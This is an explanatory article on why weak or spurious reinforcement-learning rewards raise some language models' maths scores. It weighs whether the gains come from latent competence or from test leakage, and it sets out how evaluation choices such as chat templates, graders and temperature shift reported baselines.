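# Model-task alignment: why a weak training signal can unlock abilities a language model already has

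## Large gains from almost no training signal

Model-task alignment is the degree to which a language model's existing abilities match what a task requires. It is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. The idea arose in 2025, when several research groups found that some language models improve sharply at mathematics after training that gives them almost no information about it. The groups trained models on a single question, on the models' own guesses, on wrong answers and even with feedback decided by coin flips. Scores on standard tests rose by 20 or 30 percentage points, sometimes nearly as much as after training on thousands of correct answers. One explanation is that these models already had the ability and a weak training signal was enough to make them use it. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain this explains.

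### Training with an automatic check

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training is any training after that, such as fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning. A base model can often solve a mathematics problem, but not reliably. It may use a good method on one attempt and a bad one on the next, or reach the right number but present it in a form that a grading program can't detect.

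Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a complete answer, called a rollout. The program compares the final result with a stored correct answer and returns a reward, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes answers like the rewarded ones more probable. The model never sees a worked solution during this training, so it learns only from its own text and the reward.

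Researchers usually report the outcome as pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. (The related measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.)

Most of the experiments below use an RLVR algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model samples a group of $G$ rollouts, and the checker gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse that rollout did than the rest of its group:

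$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. If the advantage is positive, the update makes those tokens more probable in that context, and if it is negative, less probable. Advantages further from zero push the probabilities harder. A rule called clipping limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and many versions of the algorithm add a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The advantage depends only on the relative rewards of answers to the same question, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) specifies.

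Suppose the model samples 8 rollouts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they do in any group. If only 1 of the 8 were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65 and each of the other seven would get about −0.38, so GRPO reinforces a correct rollout more strongly when correct rollouts are rarer in its group.

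If all 8 rollouts are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean. Every numerator is then zero, so the reward contributes no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the model. A question that the model always solves or never solves therefore provides no training signal under GRPO.

The formula does not require the rewards to differ for a good reason, though. If a coin flip decides each reward, most groups will still contain both ones and zeros, and GRPO will still compute advantages and update the model. One would expect these updates to cancel out over many groups and the model to change at random without improving, because a rollout is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, whether or not it is correct.

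### Five rewards, from correct to random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Spurious Rewards*, and it failed. The team, mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba that was pretrained with extra weight on mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems, and changed only the reward between runs. The base model scored 49.4% on their main test, MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

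| Reward | A rollout scores 1 when | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the true one | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most frequent of 64 answers that the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | its answer matches a label that is incorrect | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box, whatever is in the box | 13.8 |

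With 500 questions, chance can easily move a score by two points, so the gap between correct answers and majority votes means little. The 21.4-point gain from random rewards is about ten times that size, and almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct answers. Shao and colleagues kept both figures when they revised the paper in February 2026, and they presented it later that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

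The last three rows of the table show spurious rewards, which carry no correct information about the answer. Two of them may still teach the model something useful. To build the wrong labels, the team took the model's majority answer to each training question and kept only the questions on which that answer was wrong. Shao and colleagues suspect that many of these labels are close to the true value, so that matching one still takes mostly sound reasoning. The format reward teaches the model to put its answer where the grader checks for it, and that alone produced nearly half of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The random reward is different. In *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter from the week of the paper's first release, co-author Nathan Lambert points out that it is the only reward in the study whose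 advantages are independent of what the model writes.

The team also repeated the random run with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 instead of 0.5. Each time, accuracy on MATH-500 eventually rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, all responses received the same reward, so the model did not change, as the formula implies. In the revised paper, the team attributes the gain to clipping, which in their analysis favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to work through problems by writing Python code that is never run.

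Results on other tests were more mixed. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard American competition for school students, the correct reward added 15.3 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, and the format, wrong-label and random rewards each added about 10. On the 2025 edition, the correct reward still did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The contrast is suggestive because the 2025 questions postdate the training data of every model in the study. But each edition has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question and 10 points is three.

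The gains also depended heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues tested the same rewards on nine others: the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, two versions of OLMo 2 (from the Allen Institute) and four of Meta's Llama 3 models. Even the wrong-label reward clearly improved the general-purpose Qwen models. Outside the Qwen family, spurious rewards almost never helped and sometimes did harm. The OLMo 2 models' performance stayed roughly flat with these rewards and improved significantly only when the reward used correct answers. Smaller models were also less likely to benefit from random rewards, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to gain from them only after about 100 steps.

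This matters beyond Qwen because Qwen2.5, which had open weights and did well at mathematics, had become the default starting point for open RLVR research by 2025. Many proposals for cheaper or better-designed rewards had been tested mainly or only on it. Shao and colleagues concluded that large gains on Qwen need not reflect any real improvement in capability. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running a spurious reward as a control, like the placebo in a drug trial.

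### Four other ways to weaken the signal

One way to weaken the training signal is to shrink the training set. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question and its answer, copied to fill a batch of 128, with 8 rollouts per copy. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the result of training on a set of 1,209 questions that included this one. Accuracy on the training question approached 100% within the first 100 steps, but test accuracy kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. The team used the larger set to rank candidate questions, but the choice mattered little, since nearly every question they tried alone raised accuracy by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were questions on which the model hardly ever earned a reward, which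 gave GRPO almost no signal to learn from.

One of the two questions that Wang and colleagues studied most closely is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2048, about 12.7, but the stored label is 12.8. The base model already gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6%, so the check marked the better and more common answer as wrong. Training on this question still improved the model's performance, though the model probably didn't learn much mathematics from it. Wang and colleagues attribute a good part of the improvement from some examples, and much of the gain from full-size training sets, to the model learning to format its answers properly. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics question can also improve performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

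*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model directly on the test questions without their labels. The model samples 64 answers to each question, the most frequent one becomes the provisional label, and a rollout that matches it gets a reward of 1. The labels can improve during training because they are recomputed from the model's new answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but slipped from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A majority-vote reward is a much better signal than a random reward, since it is right whenever the majority is right, and a model whose wrong answers are scattered but whose correct answers agree can learn a lot from it.

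Zuo and colleagues also report gains outside the Qwen family, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rising from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues report that one-example training helps a small Llama model. When Shao and colleagues tried both methods on their ten models, they found strong gains on the Qwen models and, with few exceptions, little or no gain on the others. Their setups differed from the originals, so this is more a disagreement about how widely the methods work than a refutation of either paper.

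A model can also do without questions of right and wrong altogether. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, reward nothing but confidence. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens; it is zero when one token has all of it. In one version of the method, the reward for a rollout $y$ is the negative sum of the entropies at each step,

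$$r(y) = -\sum_{t} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t})$ is the model's distribution over the next token given the text so far. With this reward and no labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 43.8% to 70.8% on MATH-500, against 71.8% for GRPO with correct answers on the same questions. The method assumes that the model tends to be right when it is confident, and the authors are frank that this assumption can fail. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same reward moved the score from 40.6% to 41.0%, while reinforcement learning with correct answers took it to 52.0%. So there was something for that model to gain, and confidence was no guide to it.

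In the one-example paper, Wang and colleagues found that a training term that *raises* entropy, with no reward, added 27.4 points to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. Agarwal and colleagues got 27.0 points out of the 7-billion-parameter version by lowering entropy. They point out that training on higher entropy alone does not converge and eventually ruins the model, so the two methods are not interchangeable. Still, because raising and lowering entropy gave early gains of similar size, the direction of the change probably explains little of the gain. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, which appeared at ICML 2026, lowers entropy using one unlabelled question and about ten updates. To rule out earlier exposure to the test questions as an explanation, the team pretrained its own 7-billion-parameter model on strictly decontaminated data, and still reports substantial gains.

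The last of the four methods never rewards a correct answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) check rollouts against true answers, discard the correct ones and train only on the wrong ones, with a reward of −1. This makes wrong answers less probable, whereas the wrong-label reward of Shao and colleagues makes them more probable. On the test set of MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, while ordinary GRPO reached 76.3%.

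Zhu and colleagues explain where the improvement comes from, at least at the level of single tokens. When an update lowers the score of a token in a wrong answer, the scores of the alternatives rise in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them. If the model gave one alternative a probability of 0.4 and another 0.1, the first score rises four times as much. The penalty doesn't indicate which alternative is correct, so which one the model favors depends on what it learned earlier. The team also tested a case where they knew the model already had the ability. Qwen3-4B scores 94.5% on MATH in its "thinking" mode, and they trained it with that mode switched off. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0%, while rewarding only correct answers did not improve it.

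### Reading a reported gain

The size of these gains depends on the baseline score, and papers report different baselines for the same model. For the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Agarwal and colleagues report 43.8% on MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues 46.7%, and Shao and colleagues 49.4%. Zhu and colleagues report 63.2%, though on the full MATH test set. Different prompts are one likely reason. Shao and colleagues found that this model's score is very sensitive to the wording around the question, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it significantly before any training. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from recovering from a poorly prompted baseline rather than from learning.

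Scale also matters, and these experiments use models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and short training runs. Lambert suspected even before the random-reward result that much small-scale RLVR work was partly about formatting. But he also argued that the leading laboratories were using far more computing power for reinforcement learning, and that at such scales it could well teach models new behaviour. The results above don't rule that out, but they do show that a rise in test scores isn't proof that the reward taught the model something.

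A 25-point gain on MATH-500 after a Qwen model is trained with a new method therefore has several possible explanations. The model may have learned some mathematics, or begun to use mathematics it had already learned. It may have recalled answers from its pretraining data, or merely started putting its answers where the grader could extract them. A developer who wants to use the method on another model, or on a subject that pretraining barely covered, needs to know which explanation is correct.

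## The competing explanations and what each predicts

In the summer of 2025, two research groups published rival explanations of these gains. One group attributed them to skills the models already had, and the other to test questions the models had already been trained on.

### Competence or leakage

Haoze Wu, Cheng Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the surprising gains from random rewards, from a single training question or from penalties alone appear when model-task alignment is strong and largely disappear when it is weak. Their paper, *Mirage or Method?*, was released in August 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Model-task alignment means how good the model already was at the task, which they measure by pass@k. A task is within a model's competence when pass@k is high.

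Haoze Wu and colleagues propose that a weak training signal works by elicitation, which means making a model use an ability it already has. On an unfamiliar task, the model has to learn something new, and for that it needs accurate rewards. Wu and colleagues therefore object to treating Qwen and mathematics as a special case. If they are right, a weak signal should also work for other models on tasks those models already do well.

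Mingqi Wu and colleagues had blamed leakage a month earlier, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (AAAI 2026). Leakage, also called contamination, is the presence of test questions or their answers in the pretraining data. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on huge amounts of web text, which the team suspects included code repositories that store benchmark problems next to their solutions. A spurious reward could then lead the model to retrieve stored answers without getting any better at mathematics. When the team showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems.

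Mingqi Wu and colleagues also considered the competence explanation, which they call "Strong Math Capacity". They argue that if Qwen gains because it is good at mathematics, the same spurious rewards should also work on problems it can't have seen. They generated new arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards brought steady improvement, so they concluded that mathematical skill didn't explain Qwen's gains from spurious rewards.

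This argument also assumes that the model could already solve the fresh problems. Haoze Wu's hypothesis is about competence at the particular task, not mathematical ability in general. The fresh problems were chains of five or ten arithmetic operations whose answers often run to many decimal places, and Mingqi Wu and colleagues note that a perfect reward on one is virtually impossible. If the model almost never gets these problems exactly right, they are outside its competence, and both hypotheses predict that random rewards will fail.

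### A low starting score and a biased algorithm

Another possible explanation is that the starting score understated what the untrained model could do. Researchers often present questions in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, but a base model hasn't been trained with one. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that the template sharply reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to what it could do without the template. If this explanation is right, the gain should shrink towards zero when the untrained model is given its best prompt. The recovery doesn't show whether the model is reasoning or recalling from memory, though the team interprets it as a sign of recall.

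The training algorithm could also favour some answers even when the reward doesn't. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping has this effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the effect is far too weak to explain the improvement, and that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and describes the question as open.

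But a biased algorithm is compatible with the other two explanations. It would explain how a model changes when the reward carries no information, for example by shifting towards answers that were already probable. That shift raises the score only if the probable answers tend to be right, which either competence or leakage could explain. In the analysis by Mingqi Wu and colleagues, clipping strengthens tokens that already have a high probability, and those tokens spell out correct answers because of leakage. The same argument would work with competence in place of leakage.

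*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the algorithm alone can't explain the gains. The team took two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a further phase with more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the later model gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later model gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. The runs varied widely, but because both models were trained on identical rollouts and rewards, the difference in averages points to the models themselves.

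The competence and leakage explanations can also both be true, for different questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs that a Qwen model trained with spurious rewards improved on MATH-500 by recalling answers. The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, a newer test. The paper attributes that improvement to better formatting and latent ability, partly because the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The dispute over any one reported gain may therefore be about how much each cause contributed.

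### Four cases

The two hypotheses make different predictions only when a model has either competence or leakage, but not both. A model that recalls leaked answers will also have a high pass@k, so in the table below, competence means the ability to solve fresh problems of the same kind.

| Model and task | Spurious reward | One-shot RL (a single training question) | Correct rewards on a full training set |
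|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, leaked | Both hypotheses predict a gain | Both predict a gain | Gain |
| Competent, not leaked | Competence predicts a gain, leakage does not | Competence predicts a gain, leakage does not | Gain |
| Not competent, leaked | Leakage predicts a gain, competence does not | Leakage predicts a gain, competence does not | Gain |
| Not competent, not leaked | Neither predicts a gain | Neither predicts a gain | Gain, if the model sometimes succeeds |

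A gain here means an improvement larger than the few points a model can pick up on any task by formatting its answers better. Mingqi Wu and colleagues state the leakage hypothesis for spurious rewards, so its predictions for one-shot RL are an extrapolation. One correct label carries a little information, so a small gain from it would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 belongs in the top row. The model is good at this kind of problem and can recite many of the test questions, so both hypotheses predict everything that Shao and colleagues and the others observed there. More experiments on this model and benchmark, with new rewards or smaller training sets, can't show which hypothesis is right.

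Comparing Qwen with Llama on the same test doesn't help either. Llama-3.1-8B is weaker at mathematics and completed only 3.8% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, so replacing Qwen with Llama removes most of the competence and most of the leakage at once, moving from the top row of the table to the bottom.

The informative cases are those with only competence or only leakage. For competence without leakage, Haoze Wu and colleagues report gains from random rewards on two groups of puzzles from KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. They have no case of leakage without competence. Chen and colleagues come closest, with random rewards given to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version but may have seen the same test questions. The smaller model didn't gain as the larger one had, which they take as evidence that leakage isn't enough.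 However, Shao and colleagues saw the same small model start to gain after about 100 steps, so the result may depend on how long training lasts.

### An earlier form of the claim

The idea that post-training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining predates these experiments. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. The paper proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment (training a model to respond well to users) mainly teaches it which format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

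*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with definite answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall as the training set grew. Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of the problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time, so preference tests like LIMA's can miss a large difference in accuracy. Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", but acknowledged that the extra examples might have taught the model to apply reasoning it already had, which would be consistent with elicitation.

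Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame the dispute on undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and replace them with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

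which is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program, a short one is enough once the model is available. Nobody can compute this length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. One of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such help, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%. Higher targets can cost far more. The pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes.

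So whether LIMA's general claim holds depends on the task and the target. The hypothesis of Haoze Wu and colleagues is also conditional, since they use pass@k to identify the tasks on which a little training should help a lot.

### Is the competence hypothesis circular?

One might object that the hypothesis is true by definition. High pass@k means that the model's samples already include correct answers, and training makes some samples more common, so it may seem trivial that the correct ones become more common.

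For correct rewards, this objection is largely right. GRPO tends to make a model succeed more often at tasks it sometimes solves, but it provides no signal on tasks the model never solves. Haoze Wu and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on one logic puzzle that it never solved. After 300 steps, its entropy and answer length had hardly changed.

The objection fails for weak signals. Random rewards are as likely for wrong rollouts as for correct ones, so a high pass@k doesn't by definition imply that they will help. A majority-vote reward can even do harm when pass@k is high. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question in 20% of its samples and the same wrong answer in the other 80%. The chance that at least one of 16 samples is correct is $1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 97\%$, so the question looks well within the model's ability. But the majority answer is almost always the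 wrong one, and training towards it would push pass@1 from 20% towards zero. To explain one-shot RL, the hypothesis also requires that training on one question improves answers to others, which a high pass@k doesn't guarantee.

The hypothesis can also become circular in practice if researchers decide which tasks were within the model's competence after seeing which ones improved. Haoze Wu and colleagues avoid this in principle by defining competence as the untrained model's pass@k, but they give no cut-off between strong and weak. The starting score can't separate the two classes either. Qwen2.5-7B began at 45.2% on BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks that they class as weak for this model, but at only 27.2% and 17.2% on the two groups of KOR-Bench puzzles that they class as strong. Pass@k and the starting score can legitimately differ, but without a cut-off a borderline task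 could go in either class.

Mao and colleagues give another reason not to rely on the starting score. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems, but after the same training with correct rewards their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. The team describes such differences in terms of reachability, meaning how far and how readily training can improve a model under fixed conditions. For random rewards they measure it as

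$$\Delta_{\mathrm{rand}}(\theta_0) = \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{rand},B}(\theta_0; U))\big] - J(\theta_0),$$

where $J(\theta_0)$ is the starting model's score and the first term is its average score after random-reward training with budget $B$, taken over the random choices $U$. This is a useful measurement, but it can't explain why a model gained, because the gain is what it measures. Pass@k is a better candidate for an explanation, since researchers can measure it before training and then find that it predicted wrongly.

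### Predictions that could fail

The riskiest prediction of the competence hypothesis is that weak signals will fail on some tasks where correct rewards succeed. Success with correct rewards shows that the model had room to improve on those tasks, so a similar gain from training on one question or on majority votes would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

Haoze Wu and colleagues tested this on SynLogic, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles on which both models started near zero. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 1.5% to 42.6%. One-shot RL left it between 0.8% and 2.4%, majority votes brought it to 2.8%, and penalties alone left it at 1.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 0.8% to 21.0% with correct rewards, and no weak signal took it above 1.5%. Random rewards raised Qwen to 10.2%, far less than correct rewards did but more than the hypothesis predicts.

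Mao and colleagues found a similar contrast with synthetic arithmetic. At the end of OLMo 2's ordinary pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards only 4.3. These failures count against the idea that GRPO improves any model whatever the reward. The competence hypothesis predicts them, and so does the leakage hypothesis, because the problems were unlikely to have leaked. They therefore don't favour one over the other.

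The competence hypothesis also implies that a model should respond better to weak signals as it becomes more competent. The evidence from OLMo 2 is uneven. Shortly after mid-training began, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, though four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. Competence may make such gains possible without making them reliable. To predict these gains, a measure of competence would have to identify those three checkpoints before anyone trained them with random rewards.

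## Measuring what the base model can already do

To tell whether training activated an existing ability or taught a new one, researchers need to know what the model could do beforehand. They need to measure the base model's score under a prompt that suits it and its success rate when it gets many attempts at each question. Published starting scores are often too low, and researchers have not agreed on how to interpret the success rates.

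### What moves a starting score

A model's score on MATH-500 also depends on the software that presents the questions, samples the answers and grades them. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues measured the effect of a chat template by running several models with and without one, always taking the most probable next token.

| Model | MATH-500 without template, % | With template, % |
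|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 38.8 |

The template lowers the scores of the two base models, which had no training with it, by 22 and 28 points, and those of the other models by at most 5. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy when the evaluator leaves the template out, so no single format is fair to every model.

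The measured score also depends on the grader, which may give no credit for a correct number outside the answer box. A grader that compares strings exactly will reject 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend software that checks whether two expressions are equivalent, because otherwise a model can score higher through formatting alone. They also ran two evaluation packages on AIME 2024 with everything else fixed. One model scored 26.6% with both packages, but another scored 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with the other.

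Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each possible next token a number $z_i$ and picks token $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token. At $T = 1$, it samples from its own distribution unchanged. Across nine models already trained for reasoning, Hochlehnert and colleagues saw accuracy vary by up to 15 points as $T$ went from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. Without a template, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 68.5% over 16 samples at a temperature of 0.7, compared with 72.2% when it always took the most probable token. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore advise tuning the temperature separately for each model.

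Evaluators also cap the length of an answer. An answer that hits the cap usually has no final result and counts as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower caps reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions. A tight cap can also exaggerate the gain from training, because a model that has only learned to write shorter answers will finish more of them and score higher.

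Chance also affects scores, mostly on small tests. On AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 15 points between runs that differed only in the random seed, and by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests of that size. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers, but the test still has only 30 questions.

### An audit of seven papers

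In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning reported for their models before that training. The seven included *Spurious Rewards*, the one-example paper and three papers that reward a model's confidence. They compared each score with the model developer's own figures or with the standardized results of Hochlehnert and colleagues, and ran no models themselves. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of about 49%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%.

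In quite a few of the papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in the better evaluation. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the untrained models' reported scores were too low because of the prompt format, answer parsing, temperature, length limit and lack of worked examples in the prompt. They thought fixing these settings could bring the same improvement without any training.

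The next table applies this criticism to *Spurious Rewards*. It subtracts each of three scores for the untrained model from the scores that Shao and colleagues reported after training.

| Reward | Score after training, % | Gain over 49.4% (Shao and colleagues) | Gain over 64.3% (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Gain over 72.2% (Mingqi Wu and colleagues, no template) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
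| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Wrong label | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

The last two columns mix scores from different set-ups, and so does the audit. A reader raised this problem in the discussion under the audit. If a better evaluation added about 15 points to every model, trained or not, the gains would be as large as the papers reported. If it helped only the untrained models, most of the gains would disappear. The published numbers are consistent with both possibilities. The reader also thought 49% was believable, since Alibaba's own report gave only 55.4% for this model with four worked examples in the prompt.

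The auditors replied that Alibaba's figure was for the full MATH test set, and that two other papers also reported about 64% on MATH-500. They agreed that someone should ideally re-evaluate all the models in one set-up, but to their knowledge the papers' trained weights had not been released. The reader then argued only that the papers provide too little evidence to be confident in their conclusions.

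Hochlehnert and colleagues used a common set-up to evaluate Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models that other groups had trained from it with correct answers. The trained models scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, against 64.3% for the base model. Correct rewards therefore still gave gains of 12 to 15 points in a fair comparison, about half the size that Shao and colleagues reported. None of the three models was trained with a spurious reward, so these results don't show how much random rewards add.

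Other starting scores also look low. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 36.0% before their one-example training run. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same untrained model, though with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The gain from 51.7% would be about 22 points instead of 38.

The paper that proposed the competence hypothesis has the same weakness. Haoze Wu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 40.8% on MATH-500 before training, close to the 40.0% that Mingqi Wu and colleagues found with the chat template but far below the 64.6% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found. Random rewards raised the score to 57.5%, a gain of 16.7 points over the paper's baseline, but other groups got higher scores from the same model without training. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with correct rewards, but Agarwal and colleagues had measured 40.6% before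 training, and Zuo and colleagues had measured 48.6%. Comparisons between rewards within the paper are safer because, for each model, every run started from the same baseline and used the same test. Correct rewards took Qwen to 71.0%, well above the 57.5% from random rewards.

### Recovering from the template

Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that training largely returns Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its no-template score, here 72.2%. Their comparison is more direct than the audit's because they trained the model themselves. This recovery may explain part of the contrast between Qwen and Llama. The template lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 22 points, which training can restore, but lowers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by only 5. A weak signal that only recovered the points lost to the template would help Qwen far more, even if the two models were equally good at mathematics.

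However, the no-template score doesn't measure mathematical skill alone. When Mingqi Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 40% of each question, it gave the correct answer 41.2% of the time without the template but only 10.0% with it. A model normally can't work out an answer when most of the question is missing, so removing the template seems to restore recall as well as any reasoning.

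### Training every model before the test

A better prompt may not be enough to show what a model can do if it has had little practice with that type of test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, try to remove this disadvantage by training each model briefly before scoring it. They first use GRPO on one labelled question to teach the expected format, then use it with majority-vote rewards on the test questions, without using their labels.

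In published results, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat their base model by an average of 27.07 points. After Wang and Heckel gave all of them this treatment, the gap nearly vanished. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap on MATH-500 shrank from 49.4 points to 5.75, mainly because the base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which kept a consistent lead. It had learned from solutions written by a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of training can improve reasoning itself.

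Part of the change may come from the evaluation. The 27-point gap is based on scores from earlier papers, while the later comparison uses Wang and Heckel's own tests. They checked for overfitting by training on half of MATH-500 and testing on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both, so their training probably didn't teach the models particular answers. The check can't rule out leakage, since a model that saw all 500 questions in pretraining would do well on both halves.

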